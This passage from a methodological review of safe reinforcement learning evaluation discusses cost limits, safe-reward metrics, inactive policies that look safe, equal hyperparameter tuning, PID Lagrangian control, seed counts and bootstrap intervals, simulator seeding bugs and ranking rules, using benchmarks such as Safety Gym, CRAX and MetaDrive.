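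SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments. It calculates the best step for reward and the best step for safety, then mixes them. If the reward step would raise cost by 5 and the safety step would lower it by 10, the update has to lower cost by 7.5. A mix of five parts safety step to one part reward step does this, so the agent keeps learning the task while it becomes safer.

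The evaluation adds two measures suited to a limit of zero. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost at all. Safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero:

$$\text{safe reward}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$$

The results for PointGoal2, after 20 million training steps with five seeds, include:

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without cost | Safe reward |
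|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |

SB-TRPO combines safety and reward better than the other algorithms here, but it is far from meeting a limit of zero. Its average cost of 18 would pass the usual test, yet about a third of its episodes were unsafe, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. Safe reward should also be reported with the safety probability, because FOCOPS had the highest safe reward despite violations in two out of three episodes. When returns are negative, violations raise safe reward, because an unsafe episode with a return of −5 counts as 0.

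The paper also retrained four of the baselines with a limit of 15 and concluded that the looser limit reduced safety without a commensurate gain in reward. That holds for the Swimmer speed-limit task, where almost no episodes remained cost-free, but not for CPO on CarCircle2, where the share of cost-free episodes fell from 99% to 54% while safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On PointGoal2, Tessler and colleagues' method, RCPO, had a safe reward of about zero with a limit of zero. With a limit of 15, it reached 1.0 and kept 71% of episodes cost-free, not far from SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Zero may therefore not be the best training limit even when methods are scored against a limit of zero, and a fair test would let each baseline train with whichever limit gives it the best score.

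### When inactivity passes for safety

The easiest way for most robots to avoid hazards is to do very little. In videos of the SB-TRPO experiments, CPO's car moved back and forth near the centre of the Circle task, where it was safe but earned little reward. On the Goal task, it avoided the area with the goals and hazards. CPO's return of −1.5 on PointGoal2 is worse than a stationary robot would get, since a stationary robot would move neither towards the goal nor away from it.

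Measures taken during training have the same flaw. On CRAX's Velocity task, FOCOPS was the only one of four constrained methods that never exceeded the limit. But its return was only 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian, because its agent had barely learned to walk.

Tetteh and Fleming added a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian. The bonus came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, such as a car driving safely. One of their tests was FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track with seven stages. In 1,000 evaluation episodes at the hardest level, using policies from 20 training runs, no policy completed a stage.

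Costs still differed between methods, but Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflected less movement, which a table of costs alone would not have shown. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled and 0.99 with net progress. Two methods that drove further account for much of this correlation. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain the differences in cost. Because no method completed a stage, even those differences are weak evidence of safe driving.

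The training logs made the problem harder to see. One group of runs with the CLIP bonus logged a return of 31.8 late in training, but its task return in evaluation was 0.06. Most of the logged return came from the bonus, which a car could collect without making progress.

Inactivity may also explain part of the method's success on MetaDrive. On the hardest setting, the bonus cut the share of episodes above the cost limit from 39.2% to 26.0%, though repeat runs varied considerably. The share of episodes with no cost and a return below 20 rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. That increase is large enough to account for the whole reduction in violations, though it may not be the cause. Average return also improved, from −653 to −468, but this doesn't rule out inactivity, because a car that stays put and earns nothing raises an average that far below zero.

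A comparison can guard against this error by reporting the return from the original reward and what the agent accomplished, such as goals reached, stages completed or distance travelled. Scoring a policy that always outputs zero, which leaves the robot motionless, also helps. If a trained agent's cost and return are close to that policy's, its low cost is not evidence that it has learned to do the task safely.

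## Tuning every method on equal terms

A low return can result from an algorithm's settings rather than the algorithm itself. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one hyperparameter of PPO-Lagrangian at a time on CRAX's Push task, its return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 while its cost stayed close to the limit of 25. Any comparison of algorithms therefore also depends on how well researchers tuned each one.

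Equal tuning matters most when researchers introduce a new method. They may spend weeks adjusting it, then run the older methods with whatever settings a library provides. If the new method wins, the extra tuning could be the whole reason. Hand-tuning every method reduces the problem but leaves no record of how much effort each one received. Ray and colleagues hand-tuned the methods for the first Safety Gym results and warned that those results were not the best possible.

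### Shared defaults can favour one method

Giving every method the same defaults can still favor some methods over others. CRAX inherits its shared settings from Brax, a JAX-based simulator whose defaults suit walking and running without constraints. To see how much this mattered, Tomilin and colleagues ran a sweep, training with a range of values for each setting. They used three tasks at level 1 (Goal, Push and Reach), 300 million steps per run and three seeds per value.

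Two of the shared settings had large effects. One was PPO's clip range, ε, and the other was the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of a bonus for keeping actions varied and so encourages exploration. These are the returns on Push, with the cost in brackets:

| Method | Defaults (clip 0.3, entropy 0.005) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 | Entropy 0 | Entropy 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) | 4.7 (24.6) | 70.1 (25.0) |
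| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 4.0 (21.1) | 69.7 (24.9) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) | 9.8 (24.6) | 74.5 (25.7) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | Not used | Not used | 53.5 (26.4) | 29.3 (24.8) |

With the default settings, FOCOPS earned twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. With a clip range of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian earned far more than FOCOPS had, at almost the same constraint cost. FOCOPS has no clip range, so a poor value hurts only the other three methods. No single entropy coefficient is fair to every method either. At zero, FOCOPS earned 11 times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but at 0.02 it earned less than half as much as PPO-Lagrangian.

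FOCOPS also improves with tuning, so this doesn't prove that PPO-Lagrangian is the better algorithm. In a second sweep, Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings specific to each method and trained for 500 million steps. Lowering FOCOPS's KL coefficient from 1.5 to 0.5, which allows larger policy changes, raised its return on Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2 is still higher, and it took fewer steps. But the two tuned versions haven't been compared after equal training, and neither sweep changed two settings together.

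Three seeds are also too few to establish that a ten-point gap is real. With its default settings and 500 million steps, FOCOPS scored 52.8 on Push in the sweep but 64.3 in the main evaluation, which used ten seeds. PPO-PID's default version scored 31.4 after 300 million steps and 20.8 after 500 million. The effect of the clip range is much larger than these differences and appeared in all three PPO-based methods, so it is probably not due to chance.

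On the other two tasks, giving PPO-Lagrangian a smaller clip range removed most of FOCOPS's advantage. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 33.9 to 37.2 on Goal, where FOCOPS had 36.8, and from 38.0 to 108.7 on Reach, where FOCOPS had 112.9. But CRAX's main results all use a clip range of 0.3, so FOCOPS's strong results on the navigation tasks apply to those settings and may not hold after tuning.

### Return and cost at each fixed price

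A sweep of the Lagrange multiplier λ gives a useful reference for tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) reports such a sweep, with λ fixed throughout training. On each of four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the team trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. They rescaled the cost gradient with Stooke and colleagues' method so that λ = 1 gave reward and cost equal influence on every task.

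Each value of λ produces one pair of return and cost, and plotting all 25 pairs shows the trade-offs PPO can reach. The slope of this curve shows how much return would increase if the cost limit were slightly looser. On PointCircle1, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton1, it is close to a straight line. On Hopper's speed-limit task, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300 and then steep again.

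Spoor and colleagues call these curves empirical Pareto frontiers, meaning that no policy they found had both a higher return and a lower cost. The curves aren't the best possible trade-offs. An agent can mix two policies at random, so the best achievable curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points, but Hopper's curve does. Its shape therefore reflects the limits of PPO's training, or the smoothing applied to noisy results, as well as the task.

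The team then read off the value of λ at which each curve crossed a given limit, and compared that fixed value with two automatic updates. One was the ordinary Lagrangian update and the other was PID control. They tested two limits per task, which made 16 cases:

| Method | Cases over the limit | Cases with the best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 7 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 4 | 7 |
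| PID control | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining case, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The winner often changed with the limit. On the navigation tasks, the ordinary update won three of the four cases with a limit of 10, while PID won three of the four with a limit of 25.

The fixed λ did poorly even though it came from 250 training runs on the same task. On PointCircle1, the value chosen for a cost limit of 25 produced a cost of only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing. Copying a good λ from another experiment is also risky, because a small change in λ can change the cost a lot.

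Plotting automatic methods on the same axes helps diagnose them. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, PID control had a return of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. The ordinary update got nearly the same result with a limit of 25, with a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5. PID control had learned a reasonable policy but settled at the wrong point on the curve, so the controller needed tuning and the rest of PPO probably didn't. A policy well below the curve would point to a problem in the learning itself.

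The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours, so few teams will repeat it for every new task. Teams can use less computation by adopting the limits it recommends, which cover a steep and a flat part of each curve. These include 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 10 and 50 for PointPush1, and 5 and 400 for Ant. A method tuned at only one limit may do well there and badly elsewhere on the curve.

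### The dispute over PID control

Stooke and colleagues reported a clear benefit when they introduced PID control of the multiplier. They varied the integral gain, which is the ordinary method's learning rate, across several orders of magnitude on four Safety Gym environments. Adding proportional control reduced total violations during training at every integral gain below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it also reached combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary method never reached. The test was fair in one important respect, because the team tried the same range of learning rates for the ordinary method. However, each point averaged only four runs, and the team chose the other gains by hand.

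Later results are less favourable to PPO-PID. On CRAX's eight tasks, each run at three levels, PPO-PID met the cost limit in 19 of 24 cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 23. PPO-PID earned more reward in 11 cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 12, with one tie. Spoor and colleagues also found that neither update consistently beat the other.

Much of this conflict comes from measuring different things. Stooke and colleagues counted violations during training, while CRAX's figures of 19 and 23 refer to final policies. CRAX's training results match theirs, since at level 1 PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. All five of PPO-PID's final-policy failures were narrow, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5.

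The PID gains also matter. On Push, CRAX's default PID settings gave a return of 20.8, while the other four combinations in the sweep gave 30.1 to 38.2. CRAX also uses a small integral gain of 0.01 and caps the integral at 1, so the integral term may be too weak to remove the remaining constraint violation. Raising the integral gain to 0.1 lowered the cost on Goal from 25.1 to 24.4, though with three seeds this could be chance.

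Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. They describe it as the most common in practice, but by the paper's formulas it adjusts λ very slowly. If cost stays 10 above the limit, the integral term raises λ by 0.001 per update, so it needs 1,000 of the run's 1,750 updates to raise λ by 1. The ordinary update, with a step size of 0.035, would raise λ by 0.35 in a single update. This slow adjustment probably explains why PID control ended so far above the limit on PointGoal1.

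There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that PID control reduces violations during training, but only weak evidence that it produces better final policies. PPO's clip range affected final return on CRAX much more than PID control did. With a clip range of 0.1, PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian were within 0.2 of each other on both Goal and Push.

### Declaring the search budget

One remedy is to publish how much tuning each method received. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this when comparing its new method, Canary, with four others. Canary extends CPO to cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, at 2% in this comparison. Tangri and Calliess searched settings only for CPPO, a competing method that combines PPO with an adjustable penalty on the worst episodes.

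The search for CPPO's settings covered at least 12 combinations on each of three tasks, with two or five seeds per combination. Combinations were ranked by how well the trained agent kept to the 2% target, with reward used to break ties. The leading candidates were rerun with 30 seeds before the final choice. Canary and the two other constrained methods kept CPO's default trust region of 0.01 without any search.

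A search like this can also reveal why a method fails. On a small icy-lake grid, all 12 combinations of settings left 32% to 37% of episodes over the limit, so choosing a different combination would not have fixed CPPO. On a walking task with a battery budget, stronger control reduced violations to about twice the target, but strengthening it further made training unstable. These results are much more convincing than a single bad score from an untuned baseline.

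Tangri and Calliess conclude that their tuning budget favours the baseline over their own method, which is true for CPPO but not for the other two constrained baselines, which received no search. Their version of CPO receives a signal only when a whole episode exceeds the limit, and a trust region that works for ordinary costs may not suit such a rare signal. A declared budget also leaves out the informal choices researchers make while developing a method, such as the number of steps in each batch.

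Tuning budgets are easiest to compare in environment steps. Trying twelve combinations of settings thoroughly covers a method with one important setting but barely samples the options for a method with five. For PPO-based methods, the search should include shared settings such as the clip range, since on CRAX these affected reward more than the safety-specific ones. A fast simulator makes such a search practical. Testing twenty combinations for each of seven methods on CRAX's eight tasks, with three seeds, requires 3,360 runs, which would take about three and a half weeks on one GPU at the pace of CRAX's main evaluation.

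### One setting for every environment

Another remedy is to make each method use a single setting on all tasks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a four-step procedure:

1. Run every setting on every environment a few times, for example with three seeds.
2. Convert the returns to a common scale.
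3. Choose the setting with the highest average score across environments.
4. Run that setting many more times on each environment and report those results.

For the second step, they replace each return x on environment E with the share of all runs on that environment that did worse:

$$\text{score}(x,E)=\frac{\text{number of runs on }E\text{ with a return below }x}{\text{number of runs on }E}$$

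Each return's score is the fraction of runs it beats, counting runs from every algorithm and every setting. A return that beats 150 of 200 runs scores 0.75, whether the task's returns are in the tens or the thousands. This keeps the task with the largest returns from determining the overall result.

To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four standard algorithms 250 times with each setting on six small control tasks. They drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 separate papers. Tuning each algorithm separately for each task with three seeds gave the wrong ranking in 47% of the simulated papers on the Acrobot task and 7% on Cartpole. With 30 seeds, the figure for Acrobot was still 22%. The cross-environment procedure gave the correct overall ranking all 10,000 times, with only three seeds for tuning and 250 for the final runs. It is more reliable because each setting's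 score averages over all the tasks, but it does not give reliable rankings on individual tasks.

Using a single setting for all tasks also measures how an algorithm might do on a new task without expert tuning, rather than what it can do when an expert tunes it for each task. One of the four algorithms looked dependable when tuned for each task, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions on two of them.

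Tuning on a few tasks and applying the result to the rest can make rankings unreliable. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen tasks out of six, the ranking varied widely with the choice of tasks, even with 100 runs per setting. The same caution applies to CRAX's sweeps. Of the three values tested, a clip range of 0.1 gave PPO-Lagrangian its best result on Goal, Push and Reach, but the sweeps include none of the walking tasks, for which the original default may be better.

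The procedure doesn't account for cost, so a constrained comparison needs an extra rule. A simple one is to score any run that exceeds the cost limit below every run that stays within it. This works only if the limit is applied sensibly.

### Choosing by reward and cost, then starting afresh

The rule for picking the best setting can change the result as much as the search does. These are the returns and costs that four rules would select from CRAX's two sweeps on Push:

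| Method | Highest return | Highest return, cost at most 25 | Highest return, cost at most 26 | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.2 (24.9) | 25.3 (24.6) |
| PPO-PID | 81.4 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 4.0 (21.1) |
| P3O | 82.1 (25.9) | 38.0 (25.0) | 82.1 (25.9) | 28.8 (22.5) |
| FOCOPS | 71.2 (24.0) | 71.2 (24.0) | 71.2 (24.0) | 71.2 (24.0) |
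| Sauté PPO | 54.7 (84.5) | −5.1 (4.0) | −5.1 (4.0) | −5.1 (4.0) |

Choosing by return alone makes Sauté PPO look useful even though its cost is more than three times the limit. Choosing by lowest cost makes FOCOPS look far better than the other methods because it penalizes them for incurring cost within the limit. The constrained problem doesn't reward reducing cost below the limit, so the best rule is to rule out any result that exceeds the limit and then choose the one with the highest return.

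A strict pass mark is too sensitive to noise, though. It cuts P3O's return by more than half because P3O's better settings averaged slightly over 25 across three seeds. A tolerance of 1 avoids this, but the researcher must choose it before seeing the results and apply it to every method. Where 25 is a hard requirement, it is better to train with a slightly lower limit, such as 24, and keep the pass mark at 25.

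Whichever rule the researcher uses, the winning setting's score will tend to be too high, because a setting can win partly by luck. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true return of 50, and that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. If each setting gets three seeds, the best of the 20 averages will be about 61. With five settings, it will be about 57, so a method tuned over 20 settings will appear about 4 points better than an equally good method tuned over five. Patterson and colleagues measured this bias for a standard algorithm, DQN. With ten or fewer tuning seeds, the bias was several times larger when they tuned separately for each task than when they used one setting for all tasks.

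The same effect applies to cost. If 20 settings all have a true cost of 26 and each measured average has a standard error of 1, there is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to meet a limit of 25. A researcher who reports that measurement would wrongly describe the policy as safe.

The chosen setting may have done well partly by luck, so researchers should train it again with new seeds and report only those runs. Evaluating the saved policies for more episodes is not enough, because the luck may have been in how those policies trained. If the new runs exceed the limit, researchers should report that. Trying the next-best setting on the same seeds would turn the final test into another round of tuning.

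## Repeating runs and estimating uncertainty

Even after careful tuning, a single training run is weak evidence about an algorithm, because the same code with a different seed can produce a very different policy. A comparison therefore needs several runs per method and an estimate of the uncertainty in each method's average result.

### What a seed changes

A seed affects a run mainly by setting the neural network's starting weights and by changing the data the agent sees, through the layouts the environment generates and the random actions the agent tries. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares these two effects to nature and nurture. Small differences between runs can grow because what an agent has already learned influences the data it collects next.

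They also compare an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat, and each trained agent to one rat. A biologist wouldn't judge a subspecies by timing one rat in a maze. When they used the same algorithm to train 30 agents on a simple maze, the best and worst agents performed very differently.

### Episodes are not training runs

Testing a finished policy for hundreds of episodes measures that policy precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would have produced. In their hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained ten PPO-Lagrangian policies and tested each for 50 episodes. Overall, 31.6% of the 500 episodes were catastrophes (cost above 100), but the rates for individual policies ranged from 14% to 60%.

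The 95% confidence interval is about 9 percentage points either side of the average when calculated from the ten policies' rates. It would be about 4 points either side if the 500 episodes were independent. Testing the same policies for many more episodes would narrow the 9-point margin only to about 8 points, while training ten more policies would narrow it to about 6. Extra computing time is therefore better used for new training runs once each policy has had a reasonable number of test episodes.

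### A bootstrap over seeds

One way to calculate an interval from the runs themselves is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results. On the easiest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained three policies with plain PPO-Lagrangian and three with their CLIP reward bonus. The first row below gives each policy's catastrophe rate, and the other rows show three possible resamples:

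| | PPO-Lagrangian (average) | With CLIP bonus (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual runs | 20%, 12%, 10% (14.0%) | 28%, 50%, 20% (32.7%) | 18.7 points |
| Resample 1 | 20%, 10%, 10% (13.3%) | 28%, 28%, 50% (35.3%) | 22.0 points |
| Resample 2 | 12%, 12%, 20% (14.7%) | 20%, 20%, 28% (22.7%) | 8.0 points |
| Resample 3 | 10%, 12%, 10% (10.7%) | 50%, 50%, 20% (40.0%) | 29.3 points |

Each resample draws three rates per method with replacement, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. Each rate represents a whole training run, not a single episode. After thousands of resamples, the researcher sorts the differences and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. Here the remaining differences range from 5.3 to 35.3 points, the interval Tetteh and Fleming report.

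Three runs per method are too few to establish that the bonus made driving more dangerous, although the interval excludes zero, which suggests that it did. If the bonus had no effect, all 20 ways of splitting the six rates into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of those splits produce a gap at least this large in the same direction, so chance alone would produce such a gap 10% of the time. With three runs per method, even the most extreme result has a one-sided probability of 5%.

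The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it can only reuse the observed rates. For PPO-Lagrangian alone, it can't extend below 10% or above 20%. The standard t-interval, which accounts for uncertainty in how much runs vary, spans about 1% to 27%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per task but reliable from about ten.

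### How quickly intervals narrow

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX to measure the effect of adding seeds. They trained seven constrained methods and reward-only PPO with 20 seeds each on all eight level 1 tasks, 1,280 runs in total. They then calculated the half-width of the 95% interval (the distance from the average to either end) as a percentage of the average. For an average return of 100, a half-width of 40% means the interval runs from 60 to 140.

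The half-width of the interval, averaged over methods, tasks, reward and cost, was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly with more seeds. With three seeds, the intervals around the training curves overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear.

The early fall is faster than averaging alone would produce, since going from two runs to five cuts the standard error of an average by only 37%. A t-interval would explain much of the remaining fall, because it multiplies the standard error by 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. Beyond five runs the multiplier changes little, so halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

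The average also hides large differences between tasks. With 10 seeds, the half-width was around 5% on Goal and Circle but around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

Occasional failures like these can also make a small sample look more reliable than it is. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the other 17 did not. Suppose that four runs in five earn about 100 and the fifth earns nothing, so the true average is 80. If three runs include no failure and earn 98, 100 and 102, the t-interval runs from 95 to 105, well above the true average, and the researcher could not tell from those runs that anything was wrong. The chance of seeing no failure is 51% with three runs, 11% with ten and about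 1% with 20.

Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results. That is a sensible minimum for describing how a method performs, but readers still have to compare the interval around its average cost with the cost limit. If a method's average cost is 24 and its interval runs from 20 to 28, the experiment has not shown that the method meets a limit of 25.

### Why ranking takes more runs

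In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that reliable rankings often take too much computation to produce. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated smaller studies by sampling 10 to 1,000 of those runs per algorithm and environment, repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size.

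With 100 seeds and equal weight on every environment, the average interval was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Bootstrap intervals needed 10 to 100 seeds, depending on the weighting, to be as reliable as intended. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless it beat the others in every environment. Three algorithms with similar scores were much harder to separate than three with very different ones. Adding environments made the overall ranking more certain.

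These results don't contradict CRAX's, because estimating one score is a different task from putting several in order. The precision of a single average depends on how much runs vary. A ranking also depends on the gap between methods, which may be far smaller than the scores themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap Δ between two methods at the usual 95% confidence level, each method needs roughly this many runs:

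$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. If CRAX's half-widths are t-intervals, 5% with ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 7% of the average, and 30% implies about 42%. The number of runs needed per method would then be:

| Gap between two methods | Easiest CRAX tasks | Hardest CRAX tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the average | Under 5 | About 70 |
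| 10% | About 8 | About 280 |
| 5% | About 31 | About 1,130 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Ten seeds are therefore enough to detect large differences on any task, and small ones on tasks where results vary little between runs. They are not enough to distinguish algorithms that perform similarly on Push or Lift.

Comparing many methods requires more runs. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and if each pair has a 5% risk of showing a false difference, at least one false difference is likely. Keeping the overall risk at 5% roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

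Jordan and colleagues set an even stricter standard. They corrected for all 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, and counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals didn't overlap. Together, those two choices require about four times as many runs as an ordinary test of one pair. A looser standard would require fewer runs, but five or ten seeds would still be too few for closely matched methods.

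They advise making weaker claims about rankings and adding experiments that test how an algorithm works. With a constrained method, a researcher might test whether PID control damps swings in cost, which can be a large effect, before testing whether PPO-PID earns 5% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. When two methods' results are too close to separate, the researcher can conclude only that the experiment did not find a difference, not that the methods perform equally well.

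### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Researchers can get narrower intervals from the same runs by using a summary statistic that is less sensitive to extreme results. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. One exceptional run affects it less than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median. To summarise several tasks, they put the scores on a common scale and pool them. They then bootstrap by resampling runs within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs.

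The interquartile mean is suited to measuring typical return, but it can leave out the failures that matter most for safety. Suppose that eight of ten training runs produce policies with an episodic cost of 20 and the other two produce policies with a cost of 200. The mean is 56, more than twice the usual limit of 25. The interquartile mean is 20, so the method appears safe even though one run in five produced a dangerous policy. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean for a similar reason, because anyone who wants a reliable algorithm has to count its bad runs.

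A comparison should report the mean cost, the cost of the worst run and the number of runs over the cost limit. For return, it can also include the interquartile mean. Even if none of 20 runs exceeds the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

Excluding a run is justified only by a fault unrelated to the algorithm's performance. A run that trained normally but learned a dangerous policy has to stay in. Tetteh and Fleming found that one run in a group of three on FormulaOne had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including it would have raised the group's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1. They excluded it from the averages, listed its results separately and explained why.

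### When the same seed gives a different result

Repeating a whole experiment tests whether its uncertainty intervals are realistic. Tetteh and Fleming did this partly by accident on MetaDrive. A setting they meant to test turned out not to apply there, so they had two independently trained sets of policies with the same configuration. The second set's catastrophe rate was 7.5 points lower on the easiest difficulty setting, 6.8 points lower on the middle one, and 8.2 points higher on the hardest.

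Ordinary variation would produce gaps of about this size. On the hardest setting, the rates of individual policies had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the difference between an average of ten runs and one of five has a standard error of about 7. But the gaps are large compared with the effect under study. The CLIP bonus had cut the catastrophe rate on that setting from 31.6% to 19.4%, a fall of 12.2 points with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Averaging all 15 runs with the bonus gives 22.1% and reduces the fall to 9.5 points. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

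Reusing a seed did not reproduce a run either. On the hardest setting, four seeds appeared in both sets, and their combined catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 percentage points between the two. On FormulaOne, five pairs of reruns with identical configurations differed in return by up to 47%, and in four of the pairs, one run's cost was at some point more than twice the other's. In another repeated experiment on that task, the policy with seed 456 had an average cost late in training of 32.6 the first time and 12.1 the second, so it exceeded a limit of 25 only the first time.

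Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the seed may not remove all randomness from calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). For example, a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. The error is tiny at first, but it can alter an action, then the data, and eventually the policy. Published seeds are still useful, but anyone reproducing a result should compare averages and intervals, not individual training curves.

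Simulators can also mishandle the seeds that researchers use for evaluation. Tetteh and Fleming found several such problems:

- In Bullet-Safety-Gym's car task, requesting the same seed twice did not produce the same starting position. Two methods could not face identical episodes, so the team tested each policy for 200 episodes to average out the luck.
- Their MetaDrive evaluation requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, which look new to an agent trained on a pool of 10,000. The code kept only the remainder after dividing by 10,000, so the policies drove scenarios 0 to 49 from the training pool. The results therefore don't measure how well the policies handle unfamiliar roads.
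- MetaDrive could place different traffic on the same map each time it reset, whatever the scenario seed. A simulator reused for several episodes also kept some of its state, so one episode could affect the next.

Holding the traffic fixed and starting a new simulator for every episode dealt with the traffic problem, and five repeated episodes then gave identical returns, costs and lengths. The CLIP bonus had appeared to cut the catastrophe rate on the middle setting from 41% to 26% under an earlier protocol, but under the final protocol the rate rose slightly with the bonus, from 26% to 28%. The policies and the number of episodes also changed between the protocols, so the simulator faults may not fully explain the different results.

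A few short tests would catch these faults before an evaluation starts. Resetting twice with the same seed should give the same first observation. A fixed sequence of actions should produce the same return and cost whether its episode runs first or after several others. Logging the scenario the simulator loads, as well as the scenario number requested, would show whether the test set overlaps with the training set.

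## Ranking the methods and what published rankings show

Each method in a constrained comparison has both a return and a cost, so researchers need a rule for ranking methods on both. Published comparisons use several rules, which can put different methods first given the same results. The comparisons also differ in tasks, code and tuning, so their conclusions can conflict even when they use the same rule.

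### Feasible policies first

Ray and colleagues rank every feasible policy, meaning one that meets the cost limit, above every policy that breaks the limit. This follows from the constrained problem, in which return earned by breaking the limit does not count. They compare feasible policies trained for the same number of steps by dominance. One policy dominates another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

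Dominance leaves many pairs of algorithms unranked. Averaged over Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither dominated. On the six environments recommended for limited compute, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and a lower cost rate. A team that ran only those six would have ranked it above PPO-Lagrangian, but the cost rates differed by only 0.001 (0.322 versus 0.323), with three seeds per environment.

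Bullet-Safety-Gym and CRAX drop the cost rate and rank feasible policies by return alone.

### Averaging over tasks

Returns on different tasks have different scales. Ray and colleagues therefore compare each result with that of unconstrained PPO on the same environment, E:

$$\bar R=\frac{J_R}{J_R^{E}}\qquad \bar V=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-d)}{\max(\epsilon,\;J_C^{E}-d)}\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{E}}$$

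J_R, J_C and ρ_c are the method's return, episodic cost and cost rate. The same symbols with an E are the values for PPO, and ε is one millionth. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and an episodic cost of 75, while a constrained policy has a return of 10 and an episodic cost of 35. If the cost limit is 25, the constrained policy's normalised return is 10/20, or 0.5, and its normalised violation is (35 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 0.2.

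The violation can't go below zero, so a very safe result on one task can't cancel a violation on another, as it can in a plain average of costs. When Ji and colleagues checked their SafePO library, its version of CPO had an average cost of 0.90 times the limit over ten tasks, yet it exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks. They then divided average return by average cost to get one score per method. That ratio rewards unnecessary caution, since a return of 0.1 at a cost of 0.1 scores 1.0, while a return of 0.7 at a cost of 0.9 scores 0.78.

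Dividing by PPO's results also has problems. If PPO's cost in the example were 27 instead of 75, the same policy's violation would be 5 instead of 0.2. If PPO met the limit, the denominator would be one millionth and any excess would dominate the average, so the formula is usable only where PPO exceeds the limit.

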